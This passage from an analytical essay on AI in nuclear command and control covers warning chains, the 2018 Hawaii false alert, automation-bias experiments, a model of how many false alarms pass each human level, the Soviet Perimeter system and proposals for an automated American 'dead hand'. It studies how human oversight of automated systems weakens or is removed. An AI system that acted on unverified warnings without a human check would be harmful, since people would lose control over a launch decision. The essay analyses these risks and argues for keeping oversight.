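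Both positions allow software to draft a briefing or choose a route. They could differ over a program that alerted the president without anyone's approval, since the alert informs the decision but does not make it. The sentence Vaddi quotes does not specify how many people must handle a message, so the government could remove several posts and still keep its promise.

### The Russian chain

Less is public about how a warning reaches Russia's leaders. Saltini and colleagues describe the American and Russian systems as broadly alike, in that both are decades old, link hundreds of sites on the ground, in the air and in space, and serve a single decision-maker. By most accounts, the Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase that connects them to the command system. The briefcases could save Russia some of the time that American staff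 spend bringing advisers into a conference.

Blair wrote that Russia's General Staff could launch silo missiles by remote control, without the crews in the field. If that is still true, the Russian chain has one fewer level of people carrying out the order than the American one.

The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 gives a very rough idea of how fast a warning moves up the Russian chain. The warning apparently reached Yeltsin within the roughly eight minutes the Russians took to dismiss it, whereas the American president's briefing ends at minute 10 in Blair's timeline. A single alarm with uncertain timings does not show that the Russian chain is faster, but it gives no reason to think it is slower.

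If Russian leaders had as little warning of a submarine attack as Postol expects, even eight minutes would be too long. This may be why ChinaTalk, in the introduction to its conversation, claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Better warning satellites would also ease the time pressure, without removing anyone from the chain of command.

Other countries have shorter chains. According to Saltini and colleagues, China has a much simpler system with less old equipment to work around, and India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to their political leaders. With fewer posts, a message should need fewer relays. But losing one centre then does more damage, and Saltini and colleagues mention concerns about such single points of failure in India and Pakistan.

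### The Hawaii alert

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a missile alert to the public during a drill. According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony by an official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the recording that started the drill contained the word "exercise" three times, but also "this is not a drill". The employee later wrote that he had believed it was real. The day supervisor was out of the room because he had misunderstood which shift would run the drill.

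The machines then worked almost perfectly. The wireless carriers and most broadcasters passed the alert on within seconds, and the system gave them no discretion to question it. The correction was much slower. The times in this table come from the Congressional Research Service (2018), MPR News (2018) and ABC7:

| Time | Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | 0 | The alert went out |
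| 8:09 | 2 | The agency told the governor that it was false |
| 8:10 | 3 | Officials began to cancel it |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency denied the threat on social media |
| 8:24 | 17 | The governor repeated the denial, having forgotten his Twitter password |
| 8:30 | 23 | Staff reached FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
| 8:45 | 38 | The official correction went out through the alerting system |

The agency knew about the mistake after two minutes, so getting the correction out took the other 36 of the 38 minutes. Staff believed they had to contact FEMA before they could send another alert. The agency also had no standard procedure for a false alarm, according to an FCC lawyer quoted in NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, posted a denial on Twitter a minute before the agency did.

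Faster software would not have helped much, so this case supports the bottleneck argument less strongly than it seems to. The machines took seconds and the people took over half an hour, but with a prepared message and clear authority to send it, staff could have issued the correction soon after 8:10 and saved about 35 minutes. According to the Benton Institute's page for *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the FCC's final report concluded that reasonable safeguards and procedures would have prevented both the false alert and the long delay.

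The agency also made sending an alert slightly slower. According to *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018), two people now have to approve every test and live alert. McGinnis thought a second officer would have stopped the false alert, because only one employee believed the attack was real. Requiring that employee to click twice would probably not have stopped it.

A civil alert is an imperfect comparison with nuclear warning. The agency belonged to a state government, its message told residents to take shelter, and nobody was relying on it to decide whether to launch. The alarm began with one person's misunderstanding, and no sensor had reported a missile. Military crews also practise far more often and, at least for regional warning, have a written procedure for cancelling a false report. The military side seems to have worked well that morning. The Hawaii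 National Guard reportedly asked Pacific Command, which confirmed there had been no launch.

Still, the nuclear chain was similarly slow to correct a known error in June 1980, when the conference went on long after the command posts had recognised the false alarm.

### When the delay is a check

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that some posts check a warning before passing it on. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) says that Petrov decided not to report the Soviet alarm of 1983 up the chain, while Sankaran says he reported it as false. In either version, he did not confirm to his superiors that five American missiles were coming. If his job had been only to relay what the computer showed, they would have received a warning sooner, but it would have been false.

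An operator who repeats a radar site's report to the next office may have no further evidence and no authority to stop it, so a direct line could replace that call with little loss. The Missile Warning Center, by contrast, compares reports and can identify false information. Blair's timeline does not separate relaying from checking, so the minutes it assigns to people are an upper limit on the time better transmission could save.

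Speeding up the machines around a human check can also weaken the check. War Room (2026), a journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people in machine-speed military systems will relieve bottlenecks by bundling decisions. An officer who approves ten reports at once keeps up with the computer, but has hardly looked at any of them. The human check then still takes some time but no longer offers much protection.

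Another reply is that small savings still matter even though people take most of the time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expects AI to give decision-makers more time if it brings them relevant information quickly and accurately. Saving ten seconds at each of six steps would give the president another minute, if none of the steps runs at the same time as something slower.

AI could also do much of its useful work before an alarm. Participants in workshops described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were less worried about AI when people could check its results without time pressure than when it supported a rapid decision. Software could search records of past exercises for unanswered calls, or find communications links that often fail, and staff would have weeks to check the results. If a program drafts the president's briefing during an attack, staff may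 have only a few seconds to find a mistake in it.

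## The leader's decision and machine advice

Saving time earlier in the chain gives a president more time to think only if nothing else uses it up. Halving the three-minute assessment in Blair's timeline would end the briefing at minute 8.5 instead of minute 10. But the advisers might spend the extra ninety seconds asking whether the software is right, or the president might decide ninety seconds earlier because everyone on the line is waiting for an answer.

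### What the president has to go on

By the end of the briefing, the president has an assessment of the attack, a set of prepared options and a deadline. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, estimates that an order takes 5 to 15 minutes to carry out after it arrives. Blair allows seven minutes for this with silo missiles. If it took 15 minutes, the president in Blair's timeline would have no time to deliberate, though the longest times probably apply to submarines, which can wait to launch.

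The president may also face pressure to approve a launch. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) expects Strategic Command to push for one if it is convinced that the sensors have detected a real attack. He was answering a critic who had described the protections against unauthorised launch. Codes and two-person rules can stop a rogue officer, but they don't prevent a president from giving a valid order by mistake.

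By most accounts, American presidents rarely rehearse responding to an attack warning, and someone else usually plays the president in exercises. In a real alert, well-practised officers would therefore be briefing a president who has had less practice than anyone else on the call.

Richard Garwin's objection that the system leaves the leader able only to endorse the sensor readings fits this situation well. A president cannot judge a rocket plume or a radar track, and the officers on the line rely on the same sensors. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* made a similar complaint after the computer errors of 1979 and 1980, claiming that the system under discussion would leave the president only a "yes-no" prerogative. The magazine was campaigning against the policy, so it is a weak source for what the Pentagon intended.

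Garwin once regarded launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive. But a colleague recalls in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin* that by the end of 2015 he was urging President Obama's national security adviser to eliminate launch-on-warning options for the silo missiles. He could have held both views at once, because an option may deter an attacker and still be dangerous to have.

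His objection is slightly too strong, because a president knows some things that no sensor records, such as whether a dispute with Moscow has been getting worse. A president can also ask whether a surprise attack of this size makes sense, as Petrov did when his screen showed five missiles. Extra minutes are most useful if the president uses them for such questions. Machine advice that only restates the sensor data more clearly would not solve Garwin's problem.

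### The case for machine advice

McDonnell and colleagues think AI could improve the attack assessment, generate options and compare their risks, feasibility, collateral damage and likely effect on the adversary. Planners write options in advance, which limits the time AI could save by generating them sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) explains that one purpose of nuclear war plans is to minimise decision time in a crisis.

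Software would help more when the prepared options no longer fit, for instance because some bases have stopped responding or the attack is much smaller than planners expected. A staff might need many minutes to work out what is still possible. McDonnell and colleagues expect decision support to be useful to small battle staffs, such as those aboard aircraft, who would have to do the work of a larger headquarters after an attack.

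A single consistent picture could also save the president from reconciling several advisers' accounts, as long as it still showed any disagreement between the sensors. Software could also express uncertainty more precisely than people do on a telephone. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a leader who asks an AI whether an enemy attack is "likely". The AI answers yes because it puts the probability above 50 per cent, but the leader takes "likely" to mean a much higher probability. A president may need to be more than 99 per cent sure before launching, so the word is too vague to act on. A percentage with the reasons behind it would be better, though no easier to test than the confidence scores of warning software.

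The strongest examples come from crises that last for days. McDonnell and colleagues point out that in October 1962, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after an American aircraft photographed Soviet forces in Cuba. Software that cut this delay could have given President Kennedy an extra day while still leaving analysts time to check the photographs themselves. No comparable gain is possible during a missile's half-hour flight.

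McDonnell and colleagues also suggest training a program to favour options that avoid escalation. In their account, most of Kennedy's advisers recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and only Adlai Stevenson and, to a lesser extent, George Ball argued against military action. A program could present the case against military action if no adviser did. But a president who knew its designers had built it to recommend restraint would have good reason to discount its advice, especially in a real attack.

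### Advice that nobody has time to check

War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* accepts that AI might give commanders more time for informed decisions, but doubts that they can resist treating it as a cure for human error. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, go further and argue that the extra time may be an illusion. Even if a program has done very well in tests, its high average score cannot establish that it is right about a particular alarm, and a single false alarm could lead to nuclear war, so somebody has to check each one. Checking takes longer if the program can make mistakes that no person would make, and longer still if nobody can find out how it reached its answer.

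In terms of the time budget:

time gained = time the software saves − time people spend checking its output

If the software saves ninety seconds and the check takes two minutes, the president has thirty seconds less than before. If the staff skip the check, the president keeps the ninety seconds but relies on the software's unverified assessment of whether an attack is under way. The president still formally makes the decision, as governments have pledged, but the decision depends on that assessment.

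Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that there would probably be too little time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. He also wrote that people would be unlikely to contradict a system that reported a nuclear launch.

This objection also applies to human advice. A president cannot verify the NORAD commander's assessment in seven minutes either, and the commander already relies on computers. But the president can question the commander, who can explain the judgement, admit doubts and take responsibility for it. The objection is therefore strongest when a program replaces someone who could have answered questions, and weaker when it gives that person a fact that takes seconds to confirm, such as whether a particular satellite detected anything.

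The way a warning is presented can also influence a hurried decision. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image. Officials have always chosen such words with great care, and Wolfsthal thinks leaving the choice to software would be unpredictable.

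Amoroso and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work to explain how hurry affects decisions. Under pressure, people tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements, stay close to the first answer they hear and ignore possibilities that are not in front of them. Amoroso and colleagues apply this to lists of bombing targets, but it should also hold for a menu of nuclear responses. If the menu lists four ways to retaliate but leaves out waiting, a president may not think of it. Officers also have a reason to accept the computer's recommendation, because they can blame the computer if it is wrong but will be blamed personally if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

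### Experiments with enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave a recommendation, and the person could keep or change the first answer.

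The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, who had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether it was right or wrong. In some rounds there was no recommendation.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn used a model to estimate how often people switched after AI advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much.

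The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than this suggests, because it also counts switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, which is barely better than chance. Those who got every practice round right switched in 18 per cent of rounds after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

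In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they separated good switches from bad ones, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer.

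| Result, easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following advice, if it is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those where the AI was right. The predicted chances in the last row are higher because they cover only rounds when the AI was wrong. On either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

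The 45 per cent who rejected correct advice may be an overestimate. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, which should give about 524 rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number analysed. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. If so, people whom the AI contradicted must also have followed wrong advice more often than the published rate.

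Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, but the difference in errors remained after the researchers allowed for this. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public took theirs in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing does not matter much because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI.

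The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. Such trust would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others. A nuclear warning system would come with the strongest possible assurances about testing, so the cadets' reaction is somewhat worrying.

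Neither experiment isolated the effect of time pressure, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, did. Time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often, but it appeared to make the consequences worse, since their average performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. The AI also seemed to reduce the general decline in performance under time pressure. A warning crew would face roughly the same trade-off, because AI advice would help in most cases but lead to a worse result when it was wrong.

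### How far the results apply to nuclear warning

| | Aircraft experiments | Warning of a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members of the public, or cadets | Trained crews and commanders, then a president |
| Time available | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | About three minutes for the crews and two to ten for the president |
| Evidence | A picture to compare with a guide | Sensor data that a crew can examine and a president cannot |
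| Quality of the advice | Wrong about half the time, by design | Reliable in tests, though nearly all alarms are false |
| Other people | None | A conference of officers and advisers |
| Cost of a mistake | None | Possibly a nuclear war |

Horowitz and Kahn say that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, would identify aircraft. Their results therefore apply better to the crew that judges a satellite signal than to the president.

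Some of the differences should make people in the real system more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose. A sceptical colleague can also object during a conference. Other differences should make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning program that had worked perfectly for years would therefore be the hardest to doubt. It is unclear which effects would be stronger, so a figure such as 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often a nuclear crew would accept a false alarm.

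The experiments also did not test whether people fail to act because a machine has not alerted them. Such inaction would be the main danger if a filter hid a real missile from the crew.

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought national leaders would trust AI less because they are older, while others thought leaders often accept it more readily than the people below them. Age may not matter much, since a difference of fifty years changed the rate of switching by less than three percentage points in Horowitz and Kahn's main model.

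Both relying too much on machines and wrongly rejecting their output have contributed to fatal accidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003, when errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification, together with a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training people to distrust machines is therefore not a general solution.

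### Pressure from the missile and pressure from the software

The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies. Of the two kinds of AI use they compared, the presenters were more concerned about the one whose output people must act on quickly and cannot validate. This was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and it agrees with Amoroso and colleagues' argument about checking.

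The participants did not apply the test very consistently. They classed early warning as a lower-stakes use and decision support as a riskier one, although a warning crew also has to act on the system's output within minutes. They may have been thinking of the rule-based software that already combines warning data, which an engineer can inspect. A trained classifier that a crew could not check in time would fail the test even if it only reported launches.

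The workshop also considered whether AI meant to lengthen the time for a decision might shorten it, because fast analysis encourages people to decide fast. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that is inherent in a situation, as when a missile will land in less than thirty minutes, from time pressure that people create by adopting fast tools and then expecting everyone to keep up with them.

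Their example of created pressure is Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. They rely on reports by the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, whose anonymous sources said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged officers by the number of targets, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. If the magazines are right, the officers hurried largely because of their commanders, who could have allowed more time.

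A president facing a missile attack could be under both kinds of pressure. In Blair's timeline, the missile's flight time sets the deadline at minute 17. Faster software does not make that deadline earlier, though rivals may react to faster decisions in ways that do. But if a program shows the options by minute 8.5 and Strategic Command is pressing for an answer, the president may feel that it is time to decide. A president who answers at minute 9 decides without the radar evidence and gains no military benefit, since the silo missiles could still launch in time after an order at minute 17. Staff could reduce this risk by telling the president at the start of the briefing how late an order can be given and when the radar data should arrive.

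## Removing human levels from the chain

If people account for most of the minutes in a warning chain, removing some of them should make it faster, but the case for removing them also depends on what they do. "Taking humans out of the chain" can mean bypassing a telephone operator or letting a computer order a nuclear launch, and these need separate arguments.

### Four kinds of removal

| Change | Example | Time saved | Cost |
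|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out a relay that only forwards reports | Radar controllers ring headquarters directly, so three 40-second calls become one | 80 seconds (illustrative) | The relay can no longer notice something odd |
| Alerting several levels at once | Staff start calling the president and the advisers while crews are still judging the signal | 3 minutes (illustrative) | The president hears about signals that the crews then dismiss |
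| Removing a level that can stop a false alarm | The computer's report goes up without a crew's judgement | Up to 3 minutes in Blair's timeline | More false alarms reach the top |
| Removing the person who decides | A computer sends an order that the president approved months earlier | Up to 14 minutes in Blair's timeline | Nobody with authority judges this particular warning |

Cutting out a relay and alerting several levels at once both leave every formal check in place, so they are the natural changes to try first. China may already have shortened its chain this way for orders sent down it. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a report's forecast that nuclear orders will pass directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs a conventional campaign.

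It isn't always obvious what kind of level a post is. Hayes thinks the "walkers" in the American warning system, for example, also catch discrepancies between consoles, though they seem only to relay information.

Removing the president from the decision saves by far the most time, but the time saved is of little use in an attack by Russian ICBMs. In Blair's timeline, the Pentagon could start writing the order at minute 4 instead of minute 18, and the silo missiles would have left by minute 13, while the warheads arrive at minute 27 at the earliest. Since the radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, the United States might launch before it knew whether the satellites were right. Saving minutes elsewhere was meant to give the president more time to deliberate, and this change eliminates that time.

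Proposals for automatic retaliation are most persuasive in the case of a submarine attack on Washington. The missile lands at about minute 10, before a president on Blair's timeline could finish stating a choice, but an automatic order could go out by minute 6.

### What one more check is worth

Removing steps can give leaders more time to weigh ambiguous evidence, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, but it can also leave fewer safeguards if something goes wrong. For example, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime after the Cold War, but both could reportedly restore the wartime targets within ten seconds. A Russian missile launched without a flight plan would reportedly switch back to its wartime target automatically, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

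A simple calculation shows how much protection a level can provide. Suppose that three levels each stop 90 per cent of the false alarms that reach them, and that each level makes its mistakes independently of the others. Out of 1,000 false alarms, the first level lets through 100, the second 10 and the third only one. In general:

share of false alarms that pass = mⁿ

If each of n levels lets through a share m of false alarms, the share that reaches the top is mⁿ. When m is 0.1, three levels let through one in 1,000 and two let through one in 100. Removing any one of the three therefore makes false alarms reach the top ten times as often.

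Hart and Goldwater's figures imply about 100 possible threats to North America a year. If all of them were false, the president would receive one false warning every ten years with three human levels in the chain, and one every year with two.

The real lower levels seem to have been stricter than this in 1979 and 1980, when less than 3 per cent of possible threats went on to a threat assessment conference. All four of those conferences ended without a missile attack conference, but four cases are far too few to show that the conferences reliably stopped false alarms. A level that stopped only half of all false alarms would still stop four out of four about 6 per cent of the time.

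To weigh the minutes saved against the protection lost, suppose that a president would mistakenly launch in response to one in 10,000 of the false alarms that reached them. This figure is invented, since no president has ever launched on a warning. A mistaken launch would then happen on average once in 100,000 years with three levels and once in 10,000 years with two.

Removing the level would also give the president more time, which should make a mistake less likely. But the extra time would cancel out the extra false alarms only if it made the president ten times less likely to launch on each one. An extra minute seems unlikely to do that if the president already has seven, but it might if the president would otherwise have no time at all.

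The extra minute would also help in a real attack. If real attacks happen once in 1,000 years, there would be 100 of them in 100,000 years, along with nine additional mistaken launches. The minute would then be worth having if, in each real attack, it prevented at least 9 per cent of the harm a mistaken launch would cause. It could save some silo missiles or lead to a better choice of response, but the other side would already have started a nuclear war. Someone who thinks real attacks are much more likely, or that presidents would almost never launch on a false alarm, could reasonably conclude that the minute is worth having.

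### When the levels share their evidence

The figure of one in 1,000 is correct only if the levels are independent, which they are not when people at each level look at the same screens. If test data on the display look exactly like an attack, the second officer has no better reason to doubt them than the first officer had.

Suppose again that each level, on its own, lets through 100 of 1,000 false alarms. This time, some of those 100 are so convincing that they fool everyone who relies on the same display. The levels judge the other false alarms independently.

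| False alarms that fool every level, per 1,000 | Pass one level | Pass two levels | Pass three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 11 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If only 10 in 1,000 false alarms fool everyone, three levels let through eleven times as many as the simple calculation predicts. If 50 do, the third level stops only two or three that got past the first two. The table supports critics of long chains, because a third level that only looks at the same display again takes a minute and stops almost no additional false alarms, so removing it does little harm. It also supports critics of automation, because the two remaining levels are much weaker than they appear, and the government should not count them as two full checks.

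Adding a different source of information would help much more than adding another person, as the direct sensor reports did in November 1979 and June 1980. An officer who can check a second source is worth keeping in the chain, even if the check takes a minute.

Levels can also lose their independence because people defer to their superiors. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and warn when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes how intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched the leaders' belief that the United States wanted the ability to strike first. The program's assessments then strengthened that belief. The officers were formally separate sources, but they were all repeating what the leadership already thought, and the computer's numbers may have made that belief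 look more objective.

Adding levels can make the people at each one less careful, if they assume that someone else will catch a mistake. This would be hard to detect, because convincing false alarms are rare, so there are few chances to see which levels work.

### Real warnings that a level delays or stops

Any level that can stop a false alarm can also stop a real warning. If each level wrongly dismisses 1 per cent of real warnings, three levels stop about 3 per cent and two stop about 2 per cent. A large attack would keep producing new tracks, however, so an officer who dismissed the first report would probably delay the warning by minutes rather than stop it. A small attack on the capital might not allow time for a second report.

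How many levels a country wants therefore depends on which mistake it fears more. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, American officials worry first about false warnings, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, partly because they doubt China's warning systems could detect a sudden strike on its smaller nuclear force. China is investing in AI decision support partly so that its troops recognise and respond to such a strike sooner. A government with that priority would see a cautious officer in the middle of the chain as more of a danger than a protection.

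Alerting several levels at once could keep the crew's check without the delay, since the crew could still discredit a false alarm at minute 4, before anyone acted on it. This works only if nobody may order a launch before hearing the crew's judgement. In an ICBM attack, this rule does no harm, because an order at minute 17 is still in time. In a ten-minute attack, it leaves the president about five and a half minutes to be briefed and decide, assuming the president is already on the line.

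### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known attempt to remove levels from a nuclear chain is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes how it was supposed to work, mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. The Soviet Union would activate the system during a crisis.
2. A network of sensors would register the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
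3. After an explosion, the system would check whether it still had contact with the General Staff.
4. If no order to stop came within a set time, which accounts put at anywhere from 15 minutes to an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers would launch special rockets that flew over the country and sent launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

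In this description, a person still makes the final decision. The system removes the leaders, who are presumably dead, and all the levels between them and the bunker.

The human role is less certain than it looks in the list. Even the sources who confirm that the system was active are ambiguous about how much of it was automatic. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union investigated and perhaps built a dead hand but never put it into service. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Moscow did deploy the system, and that it would automatically have delegated launch authority to a lower-level official. Horowitz also co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

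According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning might feel forced to launch before losing the missiles. With Perimeter active, the leader could wait, confident that the Soviet Union would retaliate if the attack was real. Moscow kept the system secret from Washington, which would have made little sense if its main purpose had been to frighten the Americans.

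Perimeter therefore removed human levels to make waiting safer rather than to launch sooner. Because it relied on explosions instead of satellite data, it did not need to act before the incoming warheads landed, and sunlight on a cloud could not have triggered it. The ability to wait might have given a leader with only a few minutes of warning more time to deliberate than any improvement in computing.

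The system also had serious weaknesses. An accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could have looked like a successful American attack, and both are most likely during a crisis. The duty officers could have stopped a false alarm, but they were probably a weak check because they would have had nobody to ask, little evidence beyond what the system gave them and a clear expectation that they would launch.

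The United States automated a narrower task than Perimeter's, which was to cope if nobody had made a decision. The US Strategic Automated Command Control System, which came into use in 1968, sent emergency orders to the nuclear forces. A person had to start it, but it could then finish sending the message even if the command centres had been destroyed.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

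In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They later repeated the argument, adding "more than ever" to the title. Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the aim as effectively deterring nuclear attacks on Washington.

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. They feared that newer Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order.

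Their idea has the advantage of moving deliberation from the few minutes after an attack warning to a quiet period in which the president can consult lawyers, generals and allies for months. If a submarine attack would leave a deliberation time of less than zero, deciding beforehand may well be better. An adversary who knew about the system would also gain less from killing the president.

It is difficult to specify when the system should act. If it responds to sensor warnings, it removes the kind of human judgement that recognised the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. The display in November 1979 would have matched almost any reasonable description of a large attack. Machine learning would not solve this, since it has no real nuclear attacks to learn from.

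If the system waits for explosions, as Perimeter was supposed to, false sensor warnings matter much less, but the system also does not need to be fast. Once warheads have landed on Washington, an automatic system that responds in two minutes has little advantage over an airborne command post that responds in ten, provided the command post's crew has survived and has the authority to act.

That proviso is the best reply supporters of a dead hand have. American submarines would survive an attack on the capital, but their crews need a valid order, and if everyone allowed to give one might be dead, the surviving forces might not deter an attack. Critics can answer that this is a problem of succession and communications, and that people can solve it. The conditional launch order in the Office of Technology Assessment's scenario also pre-authorised a response, but it left people in place to notice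 if a report of explosions in Washington made no sense.

Chris McGuire takes the same position, telling ChinaTalk that "pressing the button must stay with the president". Practice seems closer to his view than to Lowther and McGiffin's. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work. The only continuing nuclear work they cited was on the cybersecurity of NC3.

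### Automation as a threat

A government might also remove the person who decides in order to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system because it would retaliate only after an attack. But they worry that a country such as Russia could use automation to take territory and warn others not to interfere.

In their account, nuclear threats of this kind usually fail for two reasons. Carrying out the threat would be irrational if the other side could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, and there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons at all. A target that knows this may assume the leader is bluffing. But if a computer will launch automatically when NATO troops arrive, the target can no longer count on the leader to back down.

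Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a survey experiment on members of the British parliament and the general public. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the nuclear threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automated launch systems would be incredibly dangerous, but governments may still be tempted to build them.

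A small increase in credibility could be enough, because the harm is so large. If p is the chance that Russia carries out the threat, N the harm from a nuclear attack and V the loss from abandoning Estonia, a government that simply compares the two should back down when:

p > V ÷ N

If a nuclear attack would be 200 times as bad as abandoning Estonia, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. Automation that raised p from 0.2 to 1 per cent would change the decision, although the threat would still almost certainly be empty. The threatening country runs the same risk, since it would face retaliation if its computer carried out the threat or launched by mistake.

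The experiment's scenario told people that the country had given up control, which a real government would have to find out for itself. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* explains that automation resides in software, so a country may find it hard to prove that it has given up control. The paper compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. An adversary might suspect that someone in Moscow could still switch the system off. But if the threshold is as low as 0.5 per cent, the adversary might back down without being convinced.

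Survey answers are also only a rough guide to what a cabinet would do after days of argument with its allies. But the result weakens the idea that more time to decide would remove the case for automation, because Russia could have hours and still want a threat that nobody could call off.

### Whether Russia has more reason to automate

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that countries will accept more automation the less confident they are that they could retaliate. The United States has submarines that an enemy is unlikely to find, so a faster or more automatic chain offers it little in return for the added risk of an accident. A country that fears losing its command posts or missiles in a first strike has more to gain from one.

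By this reasoning, Russia has a stronger case for an automatic response than the United States, as ChinaTalk also claims, because its leaders could have so little warning of a submarine attack. But the weak satellite coverage behind that short warning also makes automation more dangerous. A computer that acted on Russian warning data would have fewer independent sensors to confirm a launch and less time to wait for them. More satellites would address both problems. A system that waited for nuclear explosions before responding would avoid much of the danger, and Russia may already have one if Perimeter still works as former officers described it.

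Another risk is that American planners who consider automation reckless will wrongly assume that Russia does too, and so underestimate how far a threatened government would go. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* gives the secrecy around Perimeter as an example of how such a misunderstanding could lead to unintended escalation.

### American commitments to human control

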